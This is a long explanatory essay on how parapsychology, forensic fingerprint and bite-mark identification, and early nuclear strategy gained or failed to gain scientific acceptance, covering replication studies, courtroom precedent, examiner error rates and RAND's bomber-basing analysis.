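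Several psychology departments tried Rhine's experiments and failed to get his results. At Princeton, W. S. Cox collected 25,064 guesses from 132 people and in 1936 reported no evidence of extrasensory perception. Parapsychologists responded to criticism by hiding the cards or moving the guesser to another room, replacing hand shuffling with random numbers, and keeping the answers from the people who recorded the guesses. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, credit parapsychologists with helping to pioneer randomisation and blind procedures, both now standard in psychology.

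### Admission to the AAAS and a chair at Edinburgh

The *Journal of Parapsychology* first appeared in 1937, and the field gained a professional society, the Parapsychological Association, in 1957. The association wanted to affiliate with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had about 300 affiliated societies. E. Douglas Dean, the chemist who led the campaign, watched the decisive vote from the gallery. Mindfield's *The PA-AAAS Issue* contains his account.

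The Parapsychological Association's applications for affiliation with the AAAS failed in 1963, 1967 and 1968. For the fourth attempt, Dean sent each of the twelve members of an AAAS committee about four and a half pounds of material. The AAAS council voted in Boston on 30 December 1969. One member objected that the phenomena did not exist, so nobody could study them scientifically. Bentley Glass, the AAAS president, replied that the committee had considered this and accepted that the phenomena might not exist, but was satisfied that the association used scientific methods and was open to critics. The anthropologist Margaret Mead then argued that scientists had often investigated things the establishment did not believe in. Dean estimated that 160 to 180 members voted in favour and 30 to 35 against.

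The AAAS therefore admitted the parapsychologists for their methods, not their results. This is a reasonable basis for admission to a scientific society, but outsiders who saw the affiliation were unlikely to know about it. Dean expected the vote to protect his colleagues' university jobs and perhaps bring in money. Almost forty years later, Preposterous Universe's *American Association for the Advancement of PseudoScience* (2008) complained that the parapsychologists' homepage still displayed the affiliation prominently, which the Paleontological Society did not do.

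The physicist John Wheeler had voted against the affiliation in 1969. At the AAAS meeting in Houston in January 1979, where he shared a panel with parapsychologists, he asked the association to vote them out. He was openly doing boundary work. He did not want to stop anybody from doing or publishing psi research, but he objected that the AAAS name gave parapsychologists' fundraising "an air of legitimacy". He wanted them to supply one, two or three battle-tested findings before they could be members. Psi researchers answered in The New York Review of Books that only further experiments could settle the matter. Wheeler's attempt failed, and the society was still an affiliate in 2019.

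The writer Arthur Koestler and his wife Cynthia, who died in 1983, left money for a chair of parapsychology at a British university. Several institutions applied, and Edinburgh's psychology department won, according to the encyclopedia entry *Koestler Parapsychology Unit*. Robert Morris, who had trained in Rhine's laboratory, took up the post in December 1985 (Morris 1989, *Parapsychology at the University of Edinburgh*). The bequest secured the chair regardless of the evidence for psi. But the unit also studied ordinary processes that can pass for psychic ones, work that could be useful even if psi did not exist. Psi Encyclopedia's *Koestler Parapsychology Unit (KPU)* mentions its research on the Indian rope trick, which suggested that eyewitness reports grew more miraculous as time passed.

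### The ganzfeld experiments

In the 1970s some parapsychologists turned from card tests to the ganzfeld (German for "whole field") procedure. The receiver reclines under red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes, listens to soft noise through headphones, and describes whatever comes to mind for 15 to 30 minutes. In the usual telepathy version, a sender in a distant room concentrates on a randomly chosen picture or video clip. The receiver then tries to identify the sender's picture or clip from a set of four, so the hit rate expected by chance is 25 per cent.

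Tressoldi and Storm (2024), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, recount the argument over the results. In 1985 Charles Honorton pooled 28 studies and found a hit rate well above chance (35 or 38 per cent; later accounts differ). The psychologist Ray Hyman found flaws in Honorton's analysis. The following year the two published a joint statement agreeing that selective reporting could not reasonably explain the whole effect and setting rules for future studies. Experiments that followed the rules, with a computer choosing the targets, had a hit rate of 32.2 per cent by 1994. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 newer studies and found almost no effect (0.013 standard deviations). The statistician Jessica Utts then counted the individual trials in those studies and found 327 hits in 1,198, or 27 per cent, which was barely statistically significant.

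Tressoldi and Storm, who believe in the effect, pooled 113 results from 1974 to 2020 and estimated its size at about 0.08. They report that this estimate passed four tests for publication bias. They also calculated that bias could explain nearly all of it if positive results were at least four times as likely to be published as others, which they doubt because the field's journals publish null results. The worst weakness is that the experiments were small. They averaged 43 trials, but reliably detecting an effect of this size takes at least 245. A collection of small studies is also sensitive to decisions about which sessions to count and when to stop testing.

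In *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016) simulated 78 ganzfeld studies with a combined hit rate of 31 per cent. They assumed that parapsychologists use questionable research practices, such as relabelling a disappointing experiment as a pilot, about as often as other psychologists do. These practices could not plausibly raise a true hit rate of 25 per cent, the rate expected by chance, to the published results, but they could raise a rate of 27 per cent that far. The remaining two points might reflect psi or questionable practices that the simulation did not include.

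### Bem's experiments and their replications

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading mainstream journal. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly in 53.1 per cent of 1,560 trials, 48 more than expected by chance.

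Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated Bem's experiment as the Transparent Psi Project. They first had 15 believers in Bem's interpretation and 14 opponents, including Bem, agree on the design. The software ran on a central server and sent each guess straight to a public archive, so nobody could drop an unfavourable session unnoticed. Outside auditors checked the work. Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time.

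Some parapsychologists would explain such a result by saying that believers ("sheep") score above chance and sceptics ("goats") score below it, so the two cancel out. This resembles the analysts' habit of treating objections as resistances, but it makes testable predictions. If sheep and goats exist, people who do well on their odd-numbered trials should also do well on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was close to zero (0.026), and the experimenters' own belief in psi made no detectable difference either.

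The project could reliably detect a true hit rate of 51 per cent, but would usually have missed one of 50.2 per cent. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides stronger evidence, from three online studies with 26,483 participants.

| Experiment | Trials with erotic pictures | Hits |
|---|---|---|
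| Bem, 2011 | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Transparent Psi Project, 2023 | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| 2025 project, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| 2025 project, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| 2025 project, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

The first of the 2025 studies found no precognition, but its score looked suspiciously low. The team then registered a new prediction, that people would score below chance, and the second study confirmed it (p = 0.013). The effect disappeared in a third, larger study. The team considers a statistical accident or some other fault in the method more plausible than psi.

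These results count heavily against Bem's experiment, which had produced the largest effect of any design in an earlier meta-analysis of his methods. They count less against telepathy in the ganzfeld, which nobody has tested on this scale. Kekecs and colleagues say their study cannot rule out psi itself.

### Why good methods did not bring acceptance

Defenders argue that scientists hold psi to an unfair standard. Cardeña (2018) made their case in *The Experimental Evidence for Parapsychological Phenomena*, published in *American Psychologist*, the flagship journal of the American Psychological Association. The review covered more than 750 studies, according to *The Psychologist*. Lund University, where Cardeña is a professor, quoted its conclusion that the evidence for psi "is comparable to that for established phenomena in psychology and other disciplines".

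Even if that is true, psi does not necessarily deserve equal belief, because how far evidence should move somebody depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Tressoldi and Storm report that critics who reanalysed a set of ganzfeld studies got a Bayes factor of 330 in favour of an effect. Reasoning correctly from this result, somebody who had given psi one chance in a hundred would now give it about 77 per cent, while somebody who had given it one in a million would give it only about one in 3,000.

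There are decent reasons to consider psi unlikely before looking at the experiments. Physicists know of nothing that could carry the information. All known forces weaken with distance, and psi supposedly does not, which was Einstein's main reason for doubting it. Precognition would also require a future event to influence a present guess.

The figure of 330 also overstates the case for psi, because it compares an effect only with chance, not with error or fraud. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a set of studies contains a mistake or fraud big enough to produce the result, and one in a million that psi produced it. If both would explain a high score equally well, error or fraud remains ten thousand times more probable than psi, however small the p-value is. The critics who calculated the figure suspected poor randomisation.

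George Price made a similar argument in *Science* in 1955. He demanded one experiment whose result did not depend on trusting anyone's honesty, and described how the British researcher Samuel Soal could have faked his impressive results. In 1972 Price apologised to Soal and Rhine. In 1978 another researcher found grounds for suspecting that Soal had cheated, though not by the method Price had described.

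Better experiments can overcome this objection because they make error less probable. A score of 53 per cent in the Transparent Psi Project would have been much harder to dismiss than Bem's. Prior probability explains why the early evidence persuaded so few scientists, but the field also remains unaccepted because the effect did not appear when believers and sceptics jointly tightened the methods.

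Some critics go further and argue that psi is impossible, as Reber and Alcock did in *Why parapsychological claims cannot be true*, a reply to Cardeña. Parapsychological Association (2019) reports Cardeña's complaint that such critics infer from the impossibility that the evidence must be faulty. He has a point, since no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Alcock made a better argument in an earlier article in *Parapsychology*, that a century of research had not produced a single reliable demonstration. To answer that objection, parapsychologists would have to produce one. *Entertaining Without Endorsing* (2018) recommends a liberal standard for investigating psi and a very strict one for accepting it, which seems about right.

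### A control group for science

If psi does not exist, parapsychology shows how many positive findings trained researchers can produce when there is nothing to find, much as the placebo group in a drug trial shows how many patients recover without the drug. Kekecs and colleagues call this the "pure bias theory" of the field and point out that it has serious implications for every subject with similar research habits.

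Bem's article made psychologists take this seriously because he had used their usual methods. If those methods could support the claim that people see the future, they could presumably support any claim. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 psychology experiments and found significant results in only 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

As The Psychologist pointed out, positive psi results prove that the methods are broken only if one has already ruled out psi. The replications partly answer this objection, because they give reason to think that Bem's first result was an artefact even if psi is possible. Parapsychologists may also be an imperfect control group. They could be more committed to their hypothesis than other researchers, or more careful because they expect hostile readers.

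The Edinburgh unit has helped measure the bias. In 2012 it opened a registry where parapsychologists deposit their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The administrators question unclear plans, and nobody can withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt compared the results with those of unregistered studies in the same journals. Registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, while unregistered studies supported 95 of 204 (46.6 per cent). Researchers chose whether to register, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from flexible analysis and selective publication.

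Sixteen per cent is still more than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt warn that registration does not prevent sensory cues or poor randomisation, and that some registered studies never reported results. Believers can hope that psi explains part of the excess.

The chair and the registry helped show that many of the field's results were unreliable, which the psychoanalytic institutes rarely did for their own. One reason may be that parapsychologists had no patients or licences to lose and could gain recognition only by convincing sceptics. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began accepting studies based on their plans in 1976. *Cortex*, the first mainstream psychology journal to do so, followed in 2013.

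## Fingerprint and bite-mark identification: courts accept experts before the methods are tested

Fingerprint examiners compare marks from crime scenes with the prints of known people. Forensic dentists (odontologists) compare bite marks with suspects' teeth. The core claim of both groups has been that a trained examiner can tie a mark to one person with a negligible risk of error. American courts accepted fingerprint examiners a century before anyone tested them on a large scale. Parapsychologists, by contrast, spent decades on controlled experiments without winning general acceptance.

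Even if every person's fingers and teeth are unique, examiners may not be able to tell whose finger or teeth left a mark. A fingerprint examiner usually has only a latent print, the partial and often smudged mark that a finger leaves by accident, and smudged prints from two people can look alike. Bite marks are even less reliable because skin stretches.

### People v. Jennings and the power of precedent

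In September 1910 an intruder shot Clarence Hiller dead in his Chicago home. Police found the prints of four fingers in fresh paint on the back porch railing. Four witnesses testified that the prints belonged to Thomas Jennings, a burglar on parole whom officers had stopped nearby with a loaded revolver minutes after the shooting. The jury chose the death penalty. Jennings appealed, arguing among other things that the law did not allow fingerprint evidence.

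The Supreme Court of Illinois had no tests of examiners to consult when it decided People v. Jennings in 1911. It relied on encyclopedias, police handbooks, the witnesses' experience and the spread of fingerprinting among police forces. It also accepted that England had used the system in thousands of cases without error, which nobody could have known. Upholding the conviction was still fairly reasonable, because the judges left the jury to decide how much weight to give the prints and there was plenty of other evidence, including cartridges near the body that matched those in Jennings's revolver. But the historian Simon Cole told Smithsonian Magazine that the case is the earliest published one to discuss fingerprint evidence, which made it a precedent for the whole country.

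A precedent like this can come to stand in for a validation study:

1. The first court has no test results, so it relies on police practice and the examiners' own confidence.
2. The next court cites the first ruling and does not ask what evidence supported it.
3. Police forces hire more examiners because courts accept them, and courts then treat this wider use as a sign of reliability.
4. Juries convict, and the convictions seem to confirm the method. But if a jury convicted because of a fingerprint, its verdict is not independent evidence that the examiner was right.
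5. When a defendant finally challenges the method, the judge sees decades of rulings in its favour and no study against it, because nobody has done one.

A hundred rulings that cite one another contain no more evidence than the first. Following precedent makes sense for questions that a ruling can settle, such as what makes a contract valid, but a ruling cannot settle how often examiners make mistakes.

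A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, because he knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. He assumed that every mistake had come to light. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) describes this testimony in its review for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers. In 1984 an official handbook called fingerprinting "infallible". Examiners commonly testified that the method itself had an error rate of zero, because they blamed any mistake on the person using it.

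### Frye, Daubert and certification

In Frye v. United States (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the device had not yet gained recognition among physiologists and psychologists. Many courts adopted the resulting test, which asks whether a method is generally accepted in the relevant field. The answer depends heavily on whom the judge counts as the field. The Frye court looked to physiologists and psychologists rather than lie-detector operators. A judge who asks only fingerprint examiners whether they accept fingerprint examination will learn very little about whether it works, since they already rely on it.

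Examiners also formed associations and certification boards, such as the American Board of Forensic Odontology for dentists. These bodies could have supplied some evidence of accuracy if their members had regularly taken hard tests with known answers. But in 2015 the president of the leading American firm that tests forensic examiners told a federal commission that "Easy tests are favored by the community". PCAST remarked that pseudosciences also have societies and certificates. Nor do examiners seem to learn their field's error rate by joining the profession. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which some called a false match impossible, others put the rate for pattern evidence as high as one in two, and 79 per cent could not name a source for their estimates.

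In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check for themselves whether an expert's methods are scientifically valid and to consider known error rates, among other things. This should have caused fingerprint examiners serious trouble, but it did so only briefly, in 2002, when Judge Louis Pollak in Pennsylvania ruled that the FBI's matching criteria fell short of the Daubert standard. He then changed his mind. According to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006), a hostile account, he was persuaded that the FBI's laboratory had never made a mistake. A federal appeals court upheld the same procedures in another case in 2004.

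### The Mayfield case

In March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database, and an examiner concluded with "100 percent certainty" that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, but the FBI arrested Mayfield anyway. After the Spanish police traced the print to another man, the FBI examined that man's prints and withdrew its identification. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

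Mayfield's print resembled the one on the bag, and the examiners let the resemblance influence what they saw. The first examiner marked seven features in the latent print before comparing it with Mayfield's, then reinterpreted five of them to fit. After finding as many as ten similar points, the examiners began to see others that were not there. The inspector general also found that they had overlooked "important differences", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006).

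Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had declared matches five years earlier, but told them that the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer declared a match. The prints had not changed, so what an examiner has heard about a case can evidently alter the conclusion, though five people are too few to measure the size of the effect.

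One famous error made the FBI more willing to find out how common errors were. The bureau began having a second examiner, who did not know the first verdict, check at least the riskiest cases, and an FBI committee recommended testing examiners' accuracy. In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* at Congress's request. The council found that several routinely used methods, including bite-mark comparison, had weak scientific foundations.

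### Testing the fingerprint examiners

The first large test came out two years later. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. In the other 224, the prints came from different people, and the team made these pairs hard by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar-looking prints. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive or reject the latent print as unusable.

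The fingerprint examiners tested declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 usable comparisons of prints from different people, or 0.1 per cent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of true matches. Of the examiners, 85 per cent made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65 per cent said they knew of none they had made since training. Apparently they had not learned of such mistakes from casework, because it rarely reveals the right answer. Experience made no significant difference to accuracy. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than others, but their rate of wrong exclusions was not significantly different.

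The error rate depends partly on how inconclusive answers are counted. PCAST left them out, because juries usually hear only definite conclusions, and got one false match in 604 comparisons. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one in 306. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) applies the same correction to a test of handwriting examiners, which raises their false-match rate from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent.

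A 2014 test by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher error rate, with 42 false matches in 995 definite answers, or one in 24. Up to 35 of them may have been clerical errors, and without those 35 the rate would be 0.7 per cent. PCAST refused to drop them, since researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can get almost any rate they want, and a clerical error can also send someone to prison.

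Later tests produced results closer to those of the 2011 test. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a palm-print test of 226 examiners, with 0.7 per cent false matches and 9.5 per cent wrong exclusions. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners, who falsely matched 0.2 per cent of pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent of true matches. One participant made most of the false matches. These percentages include pairs with useless prints. Calculated the same way, the rate of wrong exclusions in 2011 was 5.3 per cent.

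Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, consider this too little evidence to call the method valid. Much of it comes from one research group, the examiners knew they were being tested, and some other studies found false-match rates of 15.9 and 18.1 per cent. Their main complaint is that there is no single method to validate. Examiners follow the same sequence of steps, but they have no common rule for how many matching features they need. This is a good reason not to apply an average error rate to a particular witness, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding that examiners as a group can usually tell prints apart.

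### What a small error rate means in a database search

Software searches a database of 58 million people for the prints most similar to a latent print, and an examiner compares the latent print with only that short list. Most people on the list are innocent, but the software chose their prints because they resemble the latent print.

Suppose examiners declare a match for 60 per cent of pairs from the same finger and for one in 1,000 pairs from different fingers, roughly as in the tests. If *p* is the share of compared pairs that come from the same finger, the share of declared matches that are correct is 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)). The table applies this formula to 10,000 comparisons, which in the two database rows come from 1,000 searches with ten candidates each.

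| Source of the candidates | Same-finger pairs | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects from other evidence, 80% of whom left the print | 8,000 | 4,800 | 2 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| Database, with the right person listed in half the searches | 500 | 300 | about 10 | about 3% |
| Database, with the right person listed in 1 search in 50 | 20 | 12 | about 10 | about 45% |

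The examiners are equally skilled in every row. In the last row, the right person's print is almost never among those they compare, so their false identifications, though rare, are nearly as numerous as their correct ones. The search that led to Mayfield was probably of this kind, since the FBI was searching an American database for somebody who had handled detonators in Spain.

The example exaggerates the danger, because candidates far down a list are usually easier to exclude than the close matches in the tests, and an independent second examiner would catch many of the errors. A larger database could increase the danger, because it is more likely to contain an innocent person with very similar fingerprints. But false matches did not increase in the 2025 test, which used the FBI's newer and larger database.

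### Testing the bite-mark examiners

Dentists long cited a 1984 study as proof that teeth are unique. The researchers measured 12 features in each of 397 bites in wax, and calculated that the chance of two bites agreeing on all of them was less than one in six trillion. They had assumed, without checking, that the features were unrelated. A 2010 study compared 344 sets of teeth directly and found 32 matches on five teeth, although under the older assumptions the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million.

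In a 1975 experiment under ideal conditions, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pigskin to the 24 volunteers who had made them. They got 28 per cent wrong when the photographs were taken immediately, 65 per cent after an hour and 84 per cent after a day. These results had been available for four decades when PCAST reviewed the field.

Certified examiners did poorly too. In a 2001 study, ten of them made false matches 15.9 per cent of the time, even though the right teeth were among the options in most of the tests. In a 2010 study, nine certified examiners wrongly matched bites to somebody 17 per cent of the time when the biter's teeth were not among the options. Both studies were small, but the rate was about one in six in both. In a study by the certification board itself, 38 examiners answered three questions about photographs of 100 injuries, including whether each was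 a human bite. At least 90 per cent of them agreed on all three answers for only eight of the injuries.

PCAST concluded that bite-mark comparison was far from scientifically valid and advised against spending much money on trying to make it valid. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Bitemark Analysis*, a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that three premises lacked support: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can read it from the mark.

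Fingerprint and bite-mark identification entered the courts in much the same way, through precedents, certificates and confident witnesses. A judge in 1990 could hardly have told from any of these which method would do better in tests. In an Australian study, fingerprint experts wrongly matched only 3 of 444 similar pairs and did much better than novices. Dental experts, by contrast, did poorly when asked whether bites came from adults or children, and so did lay people. PCAST therefore accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, though with a false-match rate much higher than most jurors would expect. Fingerprint examiners did have a real skill, but they had been wrong to think its errors were negligible.

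### Objections from prosecutors and examiners

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to President Obama to object to the logic of PCAST's report. The Justice Department argued more specifically that if one fingerprint examiner errs once in 1,000 comparisons and a second examiner checks the work, one should multiply their error rates to get one error in a million.

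Multiplying the two examiners' error rates works only if their errors are independent, and a print that misleads one examiner may well mislead another. This happened with wrong exclusions in the 2011 test. Ulery and colleagues calculated that if errors were independent, two examiners would exclude the same true match about 0.3 per cent of the time, while the better estimate from the data was 0.85 per cent. The department has a stronger case on false matches, since no two examiners made the same one in either the 2011 or the 2025 test. But those examiners worked separately, whereas in many laboratories the second examiner knows what the first decided.

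Forensic dentists complained that NIST had misused their terminology, generalised too broadly and consulted too few odontologists (AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*). Consulting more dentists may have improved the recommendations. But people without dental training can count errors when the correct answers are known, and many of those who made the errors were certified by the profession.

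### Wrongful convictions and what courts do now

Ray Krone of Arizona was convicted twice of the same murder, mainly because of a bite mark, and spent about ten years in prison before DNA cleared him in 2002. In Boston, Stephan Cowans served about six years for the shooting of a police officer after examiners matched his print to one on a glass mug. DNA cleared him in 2004, and a new examination showed that the print was not his. Quigley-McBride and Blackall report that misapplied or unvalidated forensic science of all kinds contributed to roughly half of DNA exonerations. These exonerations show that errors can survive a trial and years of appeals, but they don't give an error rate for any method, because many cases leave no DNA to test.

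PCAST argued that such cases, together with the 2009 report and its own findings, gave judges grounds to reconsider old precedents. Judges have been slow to do so. The legal scholar David Faigman and his co-authors wrote that courts had "largely ignored" a near-consensus among mainstream scientists that much routine forensic expertise is unsound (quoted on the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, 2016).

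A change to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect on 1 December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, which include reliable methods and an opinion that reflects a reliable application of them. Many judges had left doubts on these points to the jury, much as the Illinois court did in 1911. Under the official note to the new rule, forensic experts should also avoid claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective. However, the rule binds only federal courts, and state courts try most American criminal cases.

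Prosecutors can now cite several large tests of fingerprint identification, but they have nothing comparable for bite marks and may not soon. A statement of research needs in forensic dentistry on NIST's website, written after the 2023 review, still calls for studies of whether bite-mark identification works and reports no known studies under way.

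## Nuclear strategy: expertise about a war that has never been fought

Nuclear strategy is the study of how governments can use nuclear weapons, mostly by threatening to use them. Its central idea is deterrence, in which a state refrains from attacking because it expects unbearable retaliation. The field's core claims are that deterrence works under certain conditions and that experts can identify those conditions in advance. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Researchers could test fingerprint examiners on prints from known sources, but they have no comparable test for nuclear strategists.

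Suppose a strategist says that the Soviet Union will not attack as long as 200 American bombers would survive to strike back. If years pass without an attack, she may be right, but the Soviets may never have wanted to attack, or 20 bombers might have been enough. If the attack comes, millions of people will have died, and she could still argue that the Soviets must have doubted that the 200 would survive. Any field that warns of an unprecedented catastrophe has this difficulty testing its claims, including the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction. Strategists often had to guess. One academic wrote in 1961 that nobody knew whether the prospect of losing ten cities or fifty would deter the Soviets, and guessed the answer was closer to ten.

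### RAND and the bomber bases

In March 1946 the US Army Air Forces paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of civilian researchers called Project RAND. Two years later it became an independent non-profit, the RAND Corporation, with the new Air Force as its main client. The political scientist Bernard Brodie, who later joined RAND, argued in 1946 that the armed forces' chief purpose had been to win wars but must now be to avert them. If he was right, a general's experience of winning wars was less relevant than before, and civilians could compete with officers for authority over strategy.

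Their best-known success began in 1951, when RAND's head of economics asked Albert Wohlstetter to study where the Air Force should base its bombers. Wohlstetter had trained as a mathematical logician and had most recently worked for a maker of prefabricated houses. The Air Force planned to keep about 1,600 medium-range B-47s at bases in the United States and move them to bases overseas when war broke out. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four systems:

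1. Bombers fly from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union.
2. Bombers fly from overseas bases further back.
3. Bombers fly from the United States and refuel in the air from tanker aircraft.
4. Bombers fly from the United States and stop briefly at overseas bases to refuel on the ground.

The team calculated the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets with each system. The cost included tankers, base defences, and bombers lost in the air and on the ground. They then varied the Soviet attack on the bases from 30 bombs to 120.

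Ground refuelling was clearly the cheapest. In one comparison, a campaign with air refuelling cost 3.2 times as much. The close overseas bases were second best against 30 bombs, but against 120 they cost as much as air refuelling. The bases further back did worst, because they required long flights and were still within Soviet reach. The ranking of ground refuelling also hardly depended on guesses about Soviet strength, since its bombers would spend only a few hours at a time on exposed airfields.

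A surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium-bomber force even on its American bases, but adequate warning would cut the loss to less than 20 per cent.

Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's own history of this work, reports that the study convinced Air Force leaders the problem was urgent, but that they adopted only part of its solution. They decided to base the bombers at home but refuel them in the air rather than at forward bases. They expected the government to pay for the tankers, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, wanted to be free of overseas bases. Soviet hydrogen bombs had also made the forward refuelling bases more vulnerable.

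The base study was useful because its main findings depended on distances, fuel and the effects of explosions, some of which could be measured, and required little knowledge of Soviet thinking. Vick and Ashby count 188 American nuclear tests between 1951 and 1958, and in some of them testers parked aircraft at various distances from the blast. The study could show that the Soviets might be able to destroy the bombers, but not that they would try or that protecting the bombers would deter them.

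### From the Air Force to the Pentagon and the universities

Wohlstetter's team then turned the base problem into a general account of deterrence. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) argued that the force that deters an enemy is the one that would survive his attack, and that a bigger force does not help if he can destroy it on the ground. It recommended some fifty measures, such as better radar warning and aircraft shelters, at a cost of about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bombers and their defence. In 1959, Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

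Two books published in 1960 made the field famous. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, applied game theory to threats and bargaining between states. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and Schelling's work on it won him a Nobel prize in 2005. Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* argued that the United States needed civil defences that would let it recover from a nuclear war, as well as bombers that could survive an attack. Kahn suggested moving key industries into mines, and the film-maker Stanley Kubrick took the idea for the "mineshaft gap" in *Dr. Strangelove* from his book.

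In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon. Charles Hitch, who had recruited Wohlstetter, took charge of the department's budget. Columbia had founded an Institute of War and Peace Studies in 1951 and Harvard a Center for International Affairs in 1958, which gave the field a place in universities. The field also acquired a standard history, Lawrence Freedman's *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, whose four editions Egeland, Fraise and Taha have examined critically.

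### What served as evidence

Models like the one in the base study can show what follows from stated assumptions and which assumptions matter most. Wohlstetter liked to choose assumptions that favoured the options he expected to lose. If those options still lost, uncertainty about the assumptions did not matter much. This method works well for comparing airfields, but it is less helpful when nobody knows which option an assumption favours, as with assumptions about how much damage a Soviet leader would consider unbearable.

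War games can reveal a flaw in a plan if the opposing players are free to look for one. In the official games of the 1950s, the Soviet attack typically devastated the United States, which then launched a devastating counterattack. Officials found this reassuring, but RAND pointed out that the designers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance, and that the attackers too often flew into American defences they could have gone around. Even a well-designed game can't show what a real leader would do, because the players know the war isn't real.

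The strategists relied heavily on Pearl Harbor as historical evidence. At an American army staff conference in November 1941, participants thought a Japanese attack improbable "because the hazards would be too great for the Japanese". Japanese planners had been debating whether their chances were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and they went ahead although most favored the lower figure. The case shows that governments sometimes take terrible gambles, but not how often, and Japan was not facing nuclear retaliation. The British physicist Patrick Blackett complained in 1962 that Wohlstetter could not have imagined himself as a Soviet leader ordering the attack he considered rational.

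Strategists also judged arguments by their logical consistency. One example is what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, where each side may strike only because it fears that the other is about to. In a simplified version, a country loses *F* if it strikes first and *S* if the enemy does, and *q* is the probability that the enemy will strike. Waiting has an expected loss of *qS*, so striking first has the smaller expected loss whenever *q* is greater than *F*/*S*. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's bombers, *F* might be 20 and *S* 100, and a leader would attack once he thought the risk exceeded 20 per cent. If most bombers on both sides would survive, *F* might be 95, and he would wait unless he thought the risk exceeded 95 per cent. Because the enemy can make the same calculation, both sides are more nervous when their bombers are vulnerable.

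This is a powerful argument for protecting bombers, and it suggests that the United States should want Soviet bombers to be safe too. But consistency shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and consistent arguments can lead to opposite policies. In 1962 McNamara said that the main targets in a nuclear war should be enemy forces, not civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the war plan adopted that autumn aimed only 18 per cent of American weapons at cities and industry. McNamara then backed away from the idea, though no war or experiment had shown which doctrine deterred better. He did so partly because the Air Force was using it to justify bigger budgets, and partly because he came to believe that the horror of an all-out exchange was the best way to prevent one.

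### The missile gap

The strategists also needed estimates of Soviet strength for their models, and some of these estimates were badly wrong. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies began to predict a large Soviet missile force, and politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the CIA and Air Force intelligence forecasts, and Weapons and Warfare gives the figures that the official national estimate of September 1961 replaced.

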